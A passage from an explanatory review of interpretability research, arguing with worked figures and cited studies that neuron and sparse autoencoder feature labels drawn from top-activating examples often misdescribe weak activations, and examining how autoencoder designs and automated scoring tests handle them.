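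In ResNet-18, the default labels have almost disappeared by the third cluster. From that cluster up, La Rosa and colleagues often saw what they call progressive specialization: lower activations go with general concepts such as buildings or sky, and higher ones with more complex objects. One neuron responded to streets in more and more specific settings as its activation rose. Weaker activations also tended to lie around the object that the strongest ones marked. A label based on top examples would be too narrow for such a neuron but would still be related to its weaker activations.

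Some of the spatial pattern may come from the method. The last layer of ResNet-18 divides an image of the usual size into a grid of only 7 by 7 cells, which has to be enlarged for comparison with the outlines. If this is done by interpolation, a ring of intermediate values appears around every peak, whatever the neuron responds to.

Other neurons responded to unrelated concepts in different parts of their range, as neuron 368 did to windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues checked 128 random neurons by hand and judged about 85 percent to be polysemantic over the full range, though they call these judgements subjective. Mu and Andreas had found 31 percent when they looked only at the highest activations. The increase doesn't show that weak activations are more mixed than strong ones, because if each of five ranges independently had a 31 percent chance of containing unrelated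 concepts, 84 percent of neurons would have at least one such range. It does show that a clean label for the top range is weak evidence about the other four. About 15 percent of the neurons responded to related concepts throughout, and for those a label from the top examples would be a fair guide.

They also lowered the threshold step by step on 100 neurons, and colours became more common in the labels while objects became less common. This agrees with what Oikarinen and Weng saw by eye. Splitting the range more finely, into ten or fifteen clusters, added little, as fewer than 30 percent of the labels were new.

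Two papers from November 2025 develop the method further. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* addresses how to find the best possible formula, whereas the 2023 search could guarantee only the best of the candidates it kept. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, by La Rosa and Gilpin, still uses activation clusters, but its visual comparison of 20 neurons covers only the highest cluster.

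### A bias that the top images hid

O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, designed an experiment in which they knew in advance what there was to find. They trained a small classifier to distinguish white squares, ovals and hearts on a black background. In about 60 percent of the training images, the shape's position indicated its class, with squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right.

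They then ranked images by the activation of the output neuron for "square". The top six were all large squares and showed no preference for the left. Of six images from around zero, where the neuron's output changes sign, three were other shapes on the left, one was a square on the left, and two were squares elsewhere. The classifier had learned to use position, but only the images from the middle of the range hinted at this. Perhaps position hardly matters when a large square is clear, but can change the classification when the shape is less clear. Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem either, because a bias of this strength slightly improved accuracy on images where position and shape were unrelated.

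Six images are very few, but the team then applied the same idea to two standard datasets. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell land birds from water birds, and 95 percent of the training images show the bird against the matching background. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men make up one percent of the training images. A classifier can do well on average by relying on the background in Waterbirds and on the person's gender in CelebA.

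For each class, O'Mahony and colleagues collected the images for which the output neuron's value was near zero and removed those with doubtful labels. They grouped the rest by similarity. In CelebA, they found three groups: people with hair between brown and blond, pictures with problems such as poor lighting, and blond people with masculine features. The team then retrained only the last layer, on a balanced selection from these images.

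| | Accuracy on the worst group, before | After | Mean accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.4% | 87.8% | 98.1% | 97.3% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 85.5% | 95.4% | 90.9% |

Accuracy on the worst group improves a lot, though average accuracy on CelebA falls. An earlier method called GEORGE, which also needs no group labels but clusters all the images, reached only 76.2 and 53.7 percent on the worst groups. This suggests the mid-range selection helped, although the two methods also differ in how they retrain.

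The result doesn't carry over directly to hidden neurons. For an output neuron, a value near zero means that the classifier is unsure, so inputs in the middle of the range are hard cases almost by definition. A mid-range value of a hidden neuron has no such fixed meaning. O'Mahony and colleagues leave hidden layers to future work.

### Can people predict the weaker activations?

A good explanation of a neuron should let a person predict which inputs will activate it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with more than 1,900 online workers, 767 units and nine image models. Each worker saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly or negatively, then chose which of two new images activated the unit more. Random guessing would be right half the time.

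In the easy version, the two new images came from the very top and bottom of the unit's range, and workers chose correctly about 80 percent of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task harder for two of the models, ResNet-50 and a version trained with CLIP. They kept the explanatory images the same but drew the new ones from less extreme points, at the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th. It fell almost to chance when the explanations were computer-generated images instead of photographs. The units people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder versions.

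This is strong evidence that people who have seen only extreme examples can't predict much about the rest of the range, and it comes from counting correct answers rather than judging labels by eye. It doesn't quite show that the explanation is wrong outside the extremes, because the activations of the two new images also get closer together as the images become less extreme. That would make the choice harder even for someone who knew exactly what the unit tracked.

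Zimmermann and colleagues also consider the objection that their test is unfair because the moderately activating images might belong to a different concept from the explanatory ones. They reply that each unit's activations form a single peak that tapers off smoothly, so they expect similar behaviour throughout. But a single peak is weak evidence for a single concept. In the two-concept unit of the previous section, the rarer concept's peak is only a fiftieth as high as the other's and would be easy to miss on an ordinary plot. If the two averages were closer together, there would be no second peak. And if moderate activations do belong to another concept, the fault lies in the explanation rather than the test.

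### Neurons in language models since 2025

Researchers have since extended to language models the idea that a neuron's meaning depends on its activation level. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) ran texts labelled by category, such as news stories about world affairs, sports, business, or science and technology, through BERT, GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B and other models. They plotted each neuron's activations separately for each category and found that the values roughly followed a bell curve. They report that the curves for different categories overlapped little in the neurons that responded most, and more in neurons that responded less.

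They also read stories from three points on the curves of two Llama neurons. For neuron 1525, which they associate mainly with science and technology, stories near the average were about computer chips. Stories near the upper edge were about technology as a business, such as subscription plans for wireless internet, and those near the lower edge mixed science with sports and world affairs. Someone who read only the strongest examples could easily have mistaken neuron 1525 for a business neuron.

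With only two neurons and three stories per point, the curves are an illustration. The categories were fixed in advance, so the curves show how a neuron's activations divide among four known topics, and the neuron might be responding to something else. The categories' ranges can also overlap considerably. Haider and colleagues give each category a range of 2.5 standard deviations on either side of its average. If another category's average is two standard deviations away, that range still contains 69 percent of the other category's activations. When they set the activations within one category's range to zero in 30 percent of Llama's neurons, accuracy on the other news categories fell by 48 percentage points. Switching the neurons off entirely lowered it by 66 points, so zeroing only the range did less harm, but the separation was far from clean.

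*NeuronScope* (2026) gives polysemantic neurons in Llama-3.1-8B several meanings each, where an earlier method gave a single description. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) starts from a neuron's weights, arguing that activation-based methods often describe syntax neurons too generically, but it still shows its labelling model up to five top examples. Top examples also remain the usual way to illustrate neurons. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses the top five to compare two groups of neurons, but cautions that such a small sample "is not standalone evidence".

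### What inspection leaves open

Reading examples from every activation level shows us what tends to accompany an activation at that level, but not always which of those things the neuron responds to. Oikarinen and Weng's method labelled one early neuron "underwater" when it was probably responding to blue, and human annotators made the same mistake. As with the tennis ball and the court, we can separate the two by showing the neuron one without the other, for instance with pictures of blue cars.

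Interventions can test whether the rest of the network uses an activation. La Rosa and colleagues ran a small one, masking the activations in each cluster and counting how often the network's prediction changed. Masking the highest cluster changed 13.8 percent of predictions, and masking each of the three middle clusters changed 11.6 to 12.9 percent. Masking the lowest cluster, where the search had found only default labels 93 percent of the time, still changed 9.7 percent. So a range can look meaningless to a reader and still affect the output. But masking a whole band of values may disrupt a network even if those values carry no particular concept. Distinguishing such disruption from the loss of a concept takes more careful interventions, including ablations that Oikarinen and Weng carried out in later work.

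## Sparse autoencoder features inspected at low activation

The neurons in these studies weren't designed to be interpretable, so it isn't surprising that many respond to different things at different activation levels. Sparse autoencoder features are a fairer test, because a sparse autoencoder is meant to give each concept its own direction. If it succeeded completely, a feature's weak activations would mean the same thing as its strong ones, and the top examples would be enough to explain it.

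### Arabic script, level by level

Bricken and colleagues began with four features for kinds of text that a program can recognise: Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences, and base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. For each kind they built a proxy, which scores a piece of text *s* by how much likelier it is in that context than in the data as a whole:

$$\log\frac{P(s\mid\text{context})}{P(s)}$$

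For Arabic, the proxy relies on Unicode, the standard that assigns each character a number and groups characters into blocks by script. The team could then sort the feature's activations by strength and check how many occurred on Arabic text at each level, without relying on anyone's judgement.

The overall specificity of 81 percent is an average of very different figures. When the feature is barely active, only 25 percent of the tokens are in Arabic script, but above an activation of 5, 98 percent are. Suppose again that the feature is active on 1,000 tokens, of which 190 are not Arabic. If at least 25 percent of the tokens are Arabic at every activation level, at most 767 tokens can have activations above 5, and at most about 15 of those are not Arabic. The other mismatches, at least 175 of them, have activations below 5, so a list of top examples would not include them.

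At a specificity of 25 percent, the explanation is wrong about three out of four of the tokens with the faintest activations, but those activations are still informative. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens, so even the faintest activation raises the probability of Arabic from about 1 in 770 to 1 in 4.

Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the study, lists three possible causes of the mismatches. The proxy may be wrong, because it counts spaces, punctuation and line breaks, which belong to other Unicode blocks, as non-Arabic even in the middle of an Arabic sentence. The model may be uncertain about its input, which is plausible for a one-layer model that often receives a single Arabic character as two tokens. Or the autoencoder may have too few features, so that concepts without their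 own feature appear as weak activations of many others.

If the model's uncertainty causes the weak activations, they aren't really errors. A feature whose activation tracks confidence should usually be "wrong" when it is barely active, just as most days with a 25 percent chance of rain should stay dry. The feature's label would then need to be something like "how likely this is to be Arabic script".

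The other features help to separate these causes. For DNA, the mismatch came mostly from the proxy. In a random sample of examples where the feature and the proxy disagreed, the feature was responding to DNA in all but two, often to sequences with spaces between the letters, which the proxy didn't recognise. The Hebrew feature, however, does activate weakly on text in other scripts, so its mismatch is real. The team also trained a second model from a different random starting point and found a very similar Arabic feature, with a correlation of 0.91. By the same proxy, this second feature is more specific than the first at activations between 0 and 1, so proxy error is probably not the whole explanation for Arabic either.

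A feature can also activate weakly because another feature responds instead. The main Arabic feature stays at zero on five examples of the prefix "al-" ("the"), but another Arabic feature is active on all five. When the tokenizer splits a character, a third feature responds to the first token and the main feature responds to the last.

### A blind rating of 412 intervals

The team had picked these four features because they were easy to check. To see what a typical feature was like, Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated a random selection of features and neurons blind. The team sampled examples from the eleven equal-width intervals described earlier, and Jermyn scored each interval separately against a single hypothesis about the whole unit. His scores reflected how confident he was in the hypothesis, how well it fitted the examples and the output tokens that the unit promotes, and how specific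 it was. The team subjectively considered a score above 8 to mean that the unit was quite interpretable.

Jermyn scored 412 intervals across 162 features and neurons. The median score for feature intervals was 12. The median neuron scored 0, which means Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about it. Features were clearly an improvement over neurons, but the explanations fit their higher activation intervals better than their lower ones. Many features were consistent across the whole activation range, while others were consistent over the top 60 percent and quickly became harder to interpret below that.

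"The top 60 percent" refers to a feature's activation range, divided into intervals of equal width, so it can contain only a small share of the feature's total activation. In the exponential unit described earlier, with a mean of 1 and a maximum of 10, it covers everything above 4, which includes less than 2 percent of the active tokens and about 9 percent of the summed activation. Bricken acknowledges that most activations fall in the lower, less interpretable intervals, and answers that most of a feature's effect comes from the higher ones. Whether this is true depends on the shape of the distribution. It is plausible for the Arabic feature, but it would be false for an exponential one if the effect is proportional to activation.

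The ratings are also limited because they come from one person and cover about two and a half intervals per unit. The rater compared each interval with a hypothesis drawn from the full activation range, so the ratings don't directly test a label written from the top examples. Such a label might fit weak activations less well, because its writer would not have seen any.

The team suggests that some features may point slightly away from the direction they should, which would leave the strong activations clean but contaminate the weak ones. The tilted unit in the section on geometry behaves this way. Another possibility is that the random sample included too many unimportant features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) raises the same concern about uniform sampling in general, since it may underrepresent the features that contribute most to a model's behaviour. Bricken and colleagues had the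 impression that the most active features were easier to interpret than average.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The next year, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Many features represented abstract concepts that no simple program could detect, so the team measured specificity by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, use a rubric to rate how well each text matched a feature's description. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features, which the team had chosen because they seemed straightforward.

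The best known of the four is the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Its strongest activations are essentially all on references to the bridge, while its weaker ones include references to other bridges, tourist attractions and monuments. For all four features, strong activations were rated as highly consistent with the description, and specificity declined as activations weakened.

Templeton and colleagues' possible explanations included those from 2023 and interference between directions that are not quite perpendicular. They also suggested that a feature might respond most strongly to central examples of a concept and weakly to related ideas. Another of the four features covers transit infrastructure, such as trains, ferries and tunnels, and responds weakly to mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts. If the feature tracks ways of getting through or across something,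 this response makes sense, but a reader who knew only the label would probably call it a mistake. The team did not think very weak activations were especially meaningful, and said they were not too concerned about low specificity there.

The LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objected to the feature's name under the heading "A Feature Isn't Its Highest Activating Examples". The critic read the study's graph of ratings as showing that the median text on which the feature is active is "irrelevant" to the bridge, and estimated by eye that the label fits fewer than 10 percent of activations. Even if the true figure were two or three times higher, the label would still be wrong for most tokens on which the feature is active.

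The critic also thought the presentation favoured strong activations. Anthropic had named the feature after its top examples, and its best-known demonstration set the feature to ten times its maximum activation. Its feature browser showed samples from evenly spaced intervals of activation strength instead of deciles, which makes strong activations look far more common than they are. The critic suggested printing each interval's share of activations beside it, which would take almost no effort.

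One of the critic's former co-authors replied in the comments. He or she agreed that we shouldn't interpret features by their maximum activations, but argued that the size of an activation matters, because removing small activations harms the model's predictions less than removing large ones. A fairer measure would then be the sum of the feature's activations on text about the bridge, divided by the sum of all its activations.

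The same reply gives two reasons to care about weak activations anyway. First, a later feature might combine the bridge feature with one for positive sentiment. Someone who understands only the bridge feature's strong activations could then explain the later feature when the bridge is prominent, but not when weak bridge and sentiment activations combine to produce it. Second, a concept such as deception might be spread over the weak activations of several features, none of which is labelled "deception". The commenter mentions one piece of evidence against this, an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed a feature for errors in code and the model predicted the output that correct code would have given.

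In response, the critic proposed treating each feature as inactive below about half its maximum activation. This would hide the weak activations and leave labels that readers could trust. But the post had asked how many tokens have any feature that strongly active, and nobody in the exchange answered. If few do, most of a text would have no trustworthy label.

Templeton and colleagues' idea of related concepts supports a different defence. If the feature measures how closely a text is related to the bridge, a weak activation on another San Francisco landmark is a correct low reading, and the label is just too narrow. This seems right for the middle of the range but less so for the bottom. A text about a nearby landmark should count as related, but the critic's complaint is that the rating model judged the median text irrelevant. The model may have missed some connections, as a person might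 with the through-holes, but it would have had to miss a great many for this defence to hold.

### Counting tokens or summing activation

The critic counts active tokens and the defender adds up their activations, so they could agree about every rating and still disagree about the label. Bricken and colleagues had already plotted the Arabic feature by total activation. They multiplied the height of each bar in a histogram of activations by the activation level, so that a token with an activation of 6 counts six times as much as a token with an activation of 1. Most of the total came from Arabic script, as did 81 percent of the active tokens, so both methods give the same verdict on this feature.

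For the bridge feature they might not. The commenter proposed the weighted measure without calculating it, but we can work out what it would take to change the verdict. Suppose that the label fits exactly 10 percent of active tokens and that those activations are *r* times as strong as the rest. Its share of the summed activation is then

$$\frac{0.1\,r}{0.1\,r+0.9}=\frac{r}{r+9}$$

and its share of the summed squares, which matters more for reconstruction, is *r*²/(*r*² + 9).

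| Strength of fitting activations relative to the rest | Share of active tokens | Share of summed activation | Share of summed squared activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10% | 18% | 31% |
| 5 times | 10% | 36% | 74% |
| 10 times | 10% | 53% | 92% |
| 20 times | 10% | 69% | 98% |

The activations that fit the label make up most of the summed activation only if they are more than nine times as strong as the others, but they make up most of the summed squares if they are more than three times as strong. If they are between three and nine times as strong, whether "Golden Gate Bridge" is a good name depends on whether we sum the activations or their squares.

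The best measure depends on the purpose. The count is better for interpreting a random token on which the feature is active, or for setting an alarm to go off whenever the feature is active, an example the critic gives. The sum is better for estimating how much of the feature's total influence on the output the label covers, if that influence is roughly proportional to activation.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) examines models fine-tuned to behave oddly in a particular way and measures how much of the feature activity on a prompt relates to that quirk. It reports both the fraction of active features that are relevant and the fraction of total activation that belongs to them. These figures cover many features on one prompt, but as with one feature on many tokens, they can differ because weak activations count fully toward the first and add little to the second. However, the study first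 discards all but the 150 strongest features in each ranking, so neither figure includes much of the weakest activity.

### The lowest deciles

Equal-width intervals give little weight to the typical active token, so measurements by decile are a useful complement. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) uses an intruder test, in which the task is to find the one text out of five that doesn't belong. People averaged 65 percent accuracy on 56 features, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Accuracy was up to 20 percent higher when the activating texts came from the highest decile than when they came from the lowest, but even in the lowest it was well above chance. For the most interpretable features, it stayed above 75 percent in the low deciles.

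This is good evidence that the weak activations of many features are not random. But the test deliberately uses no explanation, so it only shows whether the texts in one decile have something in common with each other. They may not share it with the top examples. In the invented unit that responds strongly to A and weakly to B, the lowest deciles contain only B. People would easily find the intruder there, even though the label "A" would be wrong about every text except the intruder. A high score is therefore evidence that the weak activations aren't pure interference, but they could still come from a second concept.

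In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) describe a feature that shows how a label can fail in the lower deciles. They studied SmolLM2, a small language model, mainly with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the same vector. In the top seven deciles, the feature seems to respond to explanatory notes inside Python code. In the bottom three, which make up 30 percent of its active tokens, it responds to a wider range of text that isn't code.

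This is only one feature, chosen to illustrate the problem, but it shows that removing weak activations doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones all mean the same thing. The transcoder had already set to zero every activation that was not among the *K* largest on its token, and the weakest of this feature's remaining activations still didn't match the rest.

### How autoencoders cut weak activations

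The autoencoders in both Anthropic studies used a plain ReLU and a penalty on the sum of the activations. More recent designs remove weak activations. JumpReLU autoencoders set every value below a threshold to zero. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, they learn a separate threshold for each feature during training. TopK autoencoders keep the *K* largest values on each token (typically 32, 64 or 128). BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens, so a complex token can have more active features than a simple one.

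The penalty matters as well as the threshold. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained JumpReLU autoencoders for the Qwen3 models with a penalty on the number of active features:

$$\text{loss}=\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_0$$

Suppose a concept is present with strength *r*, its direction has length 1, and no other feature overlaps with it. Under the older penalty, the activation *a* that minimises (*r* − *a*)² + λ*a* is *r* − λ/2. With λ = 1, a strength of 0.6 gives an activation of 0.1, and a strength just above 0.5 gives one just above zero. Under the newer penalty, using the feature adds a fixed λ to the loss and removes *r*² of error, so it lowers the loss only if *r* exceeds √λ. With λ = 1, a strength of 0.6 gives an activation of zero, a strength of 1.1 gives 1.1,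 and activations between 0 and 1 never occur. The older penalty may therefore have produced some of the very weak activations in the Anthropic studies.

A weak activation in one autoencoder design may not count as an activation at all in another, because their thresholds differ. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, *Sparse but Wrong* found much higher thresholds in BatchTopK autoencoders than in JumpReLU ones. When the researchers allowed more features to be active, the BatchTopK threshold fell, as expected, but the JumpReLU thresholds rose, perhaps to offset a simultaneous rise in the encoder's constant terms. The paper also suggests that separate thresholds for each feature may help because a single cutoff can be too high for some features and too low for others.

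*Beyond a Bag of Features* points out that a learned threshold also gives researchers a natural standard for calling a feature inactive. A JumpReLU autoencoder leaves values below the threshold out of its reconstruction, but researchers can still read them from the encoder before the threshold is applied.

### Noise or information

Whether cutting weak activations is harmless depends on what they contained. Templeton and colleagues observed that rounding activations below a threshold to zero can make features more specific without much increasing the reconstruction error. This does not show that the discarded values were noise, because squared error is not very sensitive to weak activations of any kind. In the exponential unit with a mean of 1, setting everything below 1 to zero removes 63 percent of the active tokens and 26 percent of the summed activation, but only 8 percent of the summed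 squares. The reconstruction error would hardly change even if every discarded activation were a faint but genuine instance of the concept.

A better test is to feed the reconstruction back into the model and measure how well the model still predicts text. He and colleagues did this for autoencoders with targets of 80 and 160 active features per token. Doubling the target had little effect on the share of variance explained, but it generally brought the model's predictions closer to their original quality. Some of the additional activity must therefore matter to the rest of the model, despite accounting for little variance. This doesn't establish that weak activations caused the improvement, because they trained the autoencoders separately and the additional activity need not be weak.

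Quirke and colleagues ran a more direct experiment that removed weak activations. They took the *K* largest values on each token and set each positive one to 1, so a feature was either on or off. If the weak activations were only noise, this should have produced cleaner features with little loss.

The average feature did become easier to interpret, judging by automated scores. But reconstruction got worse, and substituting the binary version for the original layer did more damage to the model's predictions than substituting the ordinary version. The binary version also had new features that were active extremely often, one of them on more than half of all tokens, and these were mostly uninterpretable. In the ordinary version, no feature was active on more than 10 percent of tokens. When Quirke and colleagues weighted the scores by how often each feature was active, the binary version scored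 slightly lower than the ordinary one.

They suspect that information normally found in the low deciles had moved into the very frequent features. On this view, mixed meanings are to some extent unavoidable, and a method that removes them from one place will push them into another. The experiment fits that explanation but doesn't trace any particular piece of information from a weak activation to a frequent feature. Making activations binary removes the weak ones but also erases the difference between moderate and strong ones. In a larger version of SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, binary features scored higher even after weighting, with 0.80 against 0.66 on one test and 0.70 against 0.67 on another. That result comes from a single training run, but it suggests the trade-off may not always hold.

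A strict cut aimed at weak activations can also leave entire features rarely or never active. If a feature is never among the strongest on any token, it is always removed, and the concept it represents is lost. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) describes autoencoders trained to keep 128 activations per token and then run with only 64 or 32. As the limit tightened, far more features became almost dead, meaning active less than once in 100,000 tokens, in ordinary TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders than in a version trained to work at every limit up to 128.

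Even when a cutoff makes the label more accurate, it lowers sensitivity. Setting every activation of the Arabic feature below 5 to zero raises its specificity from 81 to 98 percent. But in the invented counts from earlier, the feature would then detect at most 752 of the 810 Arabic tokens it detects now, and its sensitivity would fall from 62 percent to 58 percent or less. Unless another feature responded to the lost tokens, what this feature contributed on them would become part of the reconstruction error.

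## Tests that predict activations from an explanation

Checking a feature's weak activations by reading them takes time and judgement, and most concepts have no standard like Unicode to settle which examples count. A quicker and more common check is to test whether the explanation alone is enough to predict when the unit will activate. A language model usually makes the predictions, and researchers use the resulting scores to compare explanations, features and whole autoencoders. The score depends heavily on which activations are tested, and many tests use mainly the strongest.

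### Four scores

The oldest of these tests is simulation, which OpenAI introduced in 2023. A language model reads the explanation and a passage of text, and predicts how strongly the unit activates on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations *â* and the true ones *a*:

$$r=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(a,\hat a)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_{\hat a}}$$

A perfect simulation scores 1, and one unrelated to the true activations scores 0. Predicting a number for every token is expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimate that simulating 100,000 features, with 100 examples per feature, costs between $3,600 and $18,700 with a mid-sized open model as the judge. They proposed several cheaper tests, two of which are now widely used.

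In detection, the judge decides whether a whole passage activates the unit. This costs about $590 for the same number of features. In fuzzing, the judge sees a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens activate the unit. The same label can score very differently on the two tests. One label, which included "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 in fuzzing because it picks out the right kind of word, but only 0.43 in detection because it is too vague about which passages contain an activating word.

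Purity starts from the activations instead. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, describe it as a measure of whether a unit's high activations belong exclusively to the concept in its label. The judge rates how well each text fits the label, and the researchers rank the texts by activation. If the ratings are a plain yes or no, and the *k*-th fitting text has rank *r*ₖ, the score is the average precision:

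$$\mathrm{AP}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{k}{r_k}$$

where *n* is the number of fitting texts. The score is 1 if every text that fits the label ranks above every text that doesn't.

### One label, six results

The invented two-concept unit shows how much the choice of examples affects test scores. In a million tokens, it activates strongly on 1,000 A tokens and weakly on 50,000 B tokens, and its label is "A". Suppose the judge always recognises A. The detection test has 100 activating examples and 100 inactive ones, so guessing would score 50 percent. Each example is short enough to contain at most one active token.

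| Test | Activating examples | Score for "A" |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The 100 strongest | 100% |
| Detection | Ten from each of ten equal-width intervals | about 74% |
| Detection | Ten from each decile | 51% |
| Simulation | Five passages with top tokens, five random passages | 0.85 |
| Simulation | The whole corpus | 0.41 |
| Purity | The whole corpus | above 0.99 |

The label gets a perfect score on the first test because all of the strongest examples are A and none of the inactive ones are. When the activating examples are drawn from every decile, only about two of the 100 are A, both from the top decile. The judge wrongly rejects the other 98, so the label does barely better than guessing.

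In the mixed sample for simulation, each passage is 64 tokens long and B occurs on its usual one token in twenty. The few very strong A activations dominate the correlation. Across the whole corpus, the correlation falls to 0.41. Its square, 0.17, is A's share of the summed squared activation. Simulation therefore gives strong activations more weight even when the sample is fair, whereas detection counts every example equally.

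Purity is nearly perfect because almost every A token ranks above almost every B token. Texts that rank below the last one that fits the explanation don't affect average precision, so adding a million more B tokens with activations near 3 would barely change the score. That is reasonable for a measure of high activations, but a reader could easily mistake the high score for evidence that the unit responds only to A.

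The weak activations of the second unit described earlier are all fainter instances of A, so it would score 100 percent for detection in every row. Testing each decile therefore distinguishes the two units.

### From top examples to deciles

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes OpenAI's first tests, in which the team wrote explanations from the top 20 of 50,000 texts and scored them in two ways. One score used only random texts, and the other, called top-and-random, also included the strongest examples. The team added these because neurons activate rarely, so a small random sample may contain hardly any activations. It also wanted to know whether the method would work if polysemantic neurons were no longer a problem.

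Even with this help, many explanations scored poorly. The average top-and-random score for neurons in layer 10 was only 0.147. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the explanations that looked most reliable, those for the top 0.6 percent of neurons.

Simulation can also score broad labels too highly. EleutherAI points out that a judge could mark every "stop" for a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't", and still achieve a high correlation. The researchers therefore added inactive text to the test and took the active examples from all deciles. Detection made this practical, because a yes-or-no answer about a passage needs far fewer tokens than a number for each word.

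Paulo and colleagues then compared labels for more than 500 features, generated from the top examples, a random sample of active examples, or a sample spread evenly across the activation deciles. They tested each label on 100 inactive examples and 100 active ones, ten from each decile.

The labels from top examples were better than those from broader samples at rejecting inactive text, but worse at recognising active text below the top of the range, especially in the lowest deciles. Their average scores were also lower. Accuracy fell in the low deciles for both kinds of label, but less steeply for those from broader samples. Paulo and colleagues describe the labels from top examples as having lower sensitivity, which in this report's terms is lower specificity at weak activations.

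This is direct evidence that labels from top examples fit weak activations less well than they could. The comparison covers hundreds of features and keeps the features and the test the same. Paulo and colleagues note that a test on only the strongest examples would have missed this poorer fit.

Random and decile samples produced very similar scores, which makes sense because a random sample of active examples has about a tenth of its members in each decile. So a researcher who wants a broader label doesn't need to sort the activations first.

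### When a wider sample makes the label worse

A broader sample doesn't always help. Paulo and colleagues describe two features that came out in opposite ways:

| Feature | Label from top examples: fuzzing, detection | Label from the whole range: fuzzing, detection |
|---|---|---|
| Buffers | 0.80, 0.74 | 0.95, 0.93 |
| Food | 0.89, 0.89 | 0.57, 0.54 |

For the buffer feature, the top examples suggested something that separates or protects one thing from another. Examples from the whole activation range showed that the feature also activates on "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. For the food feature, the top examples led to a clear label about meals and leftovers, but the wider sample led to a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which was little better than guessing.

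The food label from top examples also did well on a test that included every decile. Its accuracy of 0.89 means it failed on at most 22 of the 100 active examples. So for this feature, the theme of the strongest activations continues through most of the range, and the weaker examples only made it harder for the labelling model to identify. It would be sensible to write both kinds of label and keep whichever scores better across the deciles.

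Another solution is to give a unit more than one description. PRISM (Kopf and colleagues, 2025) groups a unit's activating texts by meaning and describes each group separately. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) object in *Circuit Insights* that grouping texts by meaning can fail to show why a feature activated. Their method, CircuitLens, groups texts by which earlier parts of the network contributed to the activation.

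CircuitLens also samples activations from below the top of the range. It sorts activations into 20 bins and draws 100 examples, weighting the bins so that one with a thousand times as many activations as another supplies only about twice as many examples. A language model describes each group and then merges the descriptions into one.

For the invented unit, a merged label of "A or B" would pass detection at every activation level, but someone who sees an activation of 3 couldn't learn from it that the activation almost certainly means B. Separate descriptions would be more useful if each came with its range of activations, as in La Rosa and colleagues' formulas for image neurons.

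### What a high average leaves out

Even a test that samples every decile usually produces a single average score. If a label is right about all inactive text and the top nine deciles but wrong about all of the lowest, its accuracy is still 95 percent. If it is wrong about all of the bottom three deciles, as the label for code comments might be in Quirke and colleagues' example, its accuracy is 85 percent. The median detection score in Paulo and colleagues' main experiments was about 0.74, so such a label could score well above the median despite being wrong about 30 percent of active examples.

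The inactive half of the test has a different weakness, because researchers usually choose inactive text at random and most random text has nothing to do with the label. Suppose a feature is active in one passage in 1,000, and its label fits all of those passages and one percent of the others. Its detection score is 99.5 percent. But for every passage that activates the feature, about ten others fit the label without activating it, so the feature's sensitivity to the named concept is only about 9 percent.

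In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for such gaps without using labels. They gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature and had it write ten more of the same kind. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activated it.

They applied this test to an autoencoder with about a million features. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Poor writing by the language model doesn't seem to be the cause, because people judged 79 percent of the texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83 percent of the texts that did activate it.

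About 94 percent of the high-scoring features therefore passed the halfway mark. But the study evaluated only 2,061 of the 10,000 features it sampled, because it excluded rare ones and those that stopped activating when the text was shortened. Ten of the 15 examples were top examples, and the choice of the other five favoured strong activations. The results show that a feature can miss clear instances of its concept, but not what its weak activations mean.

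### Weak examples among strong ones

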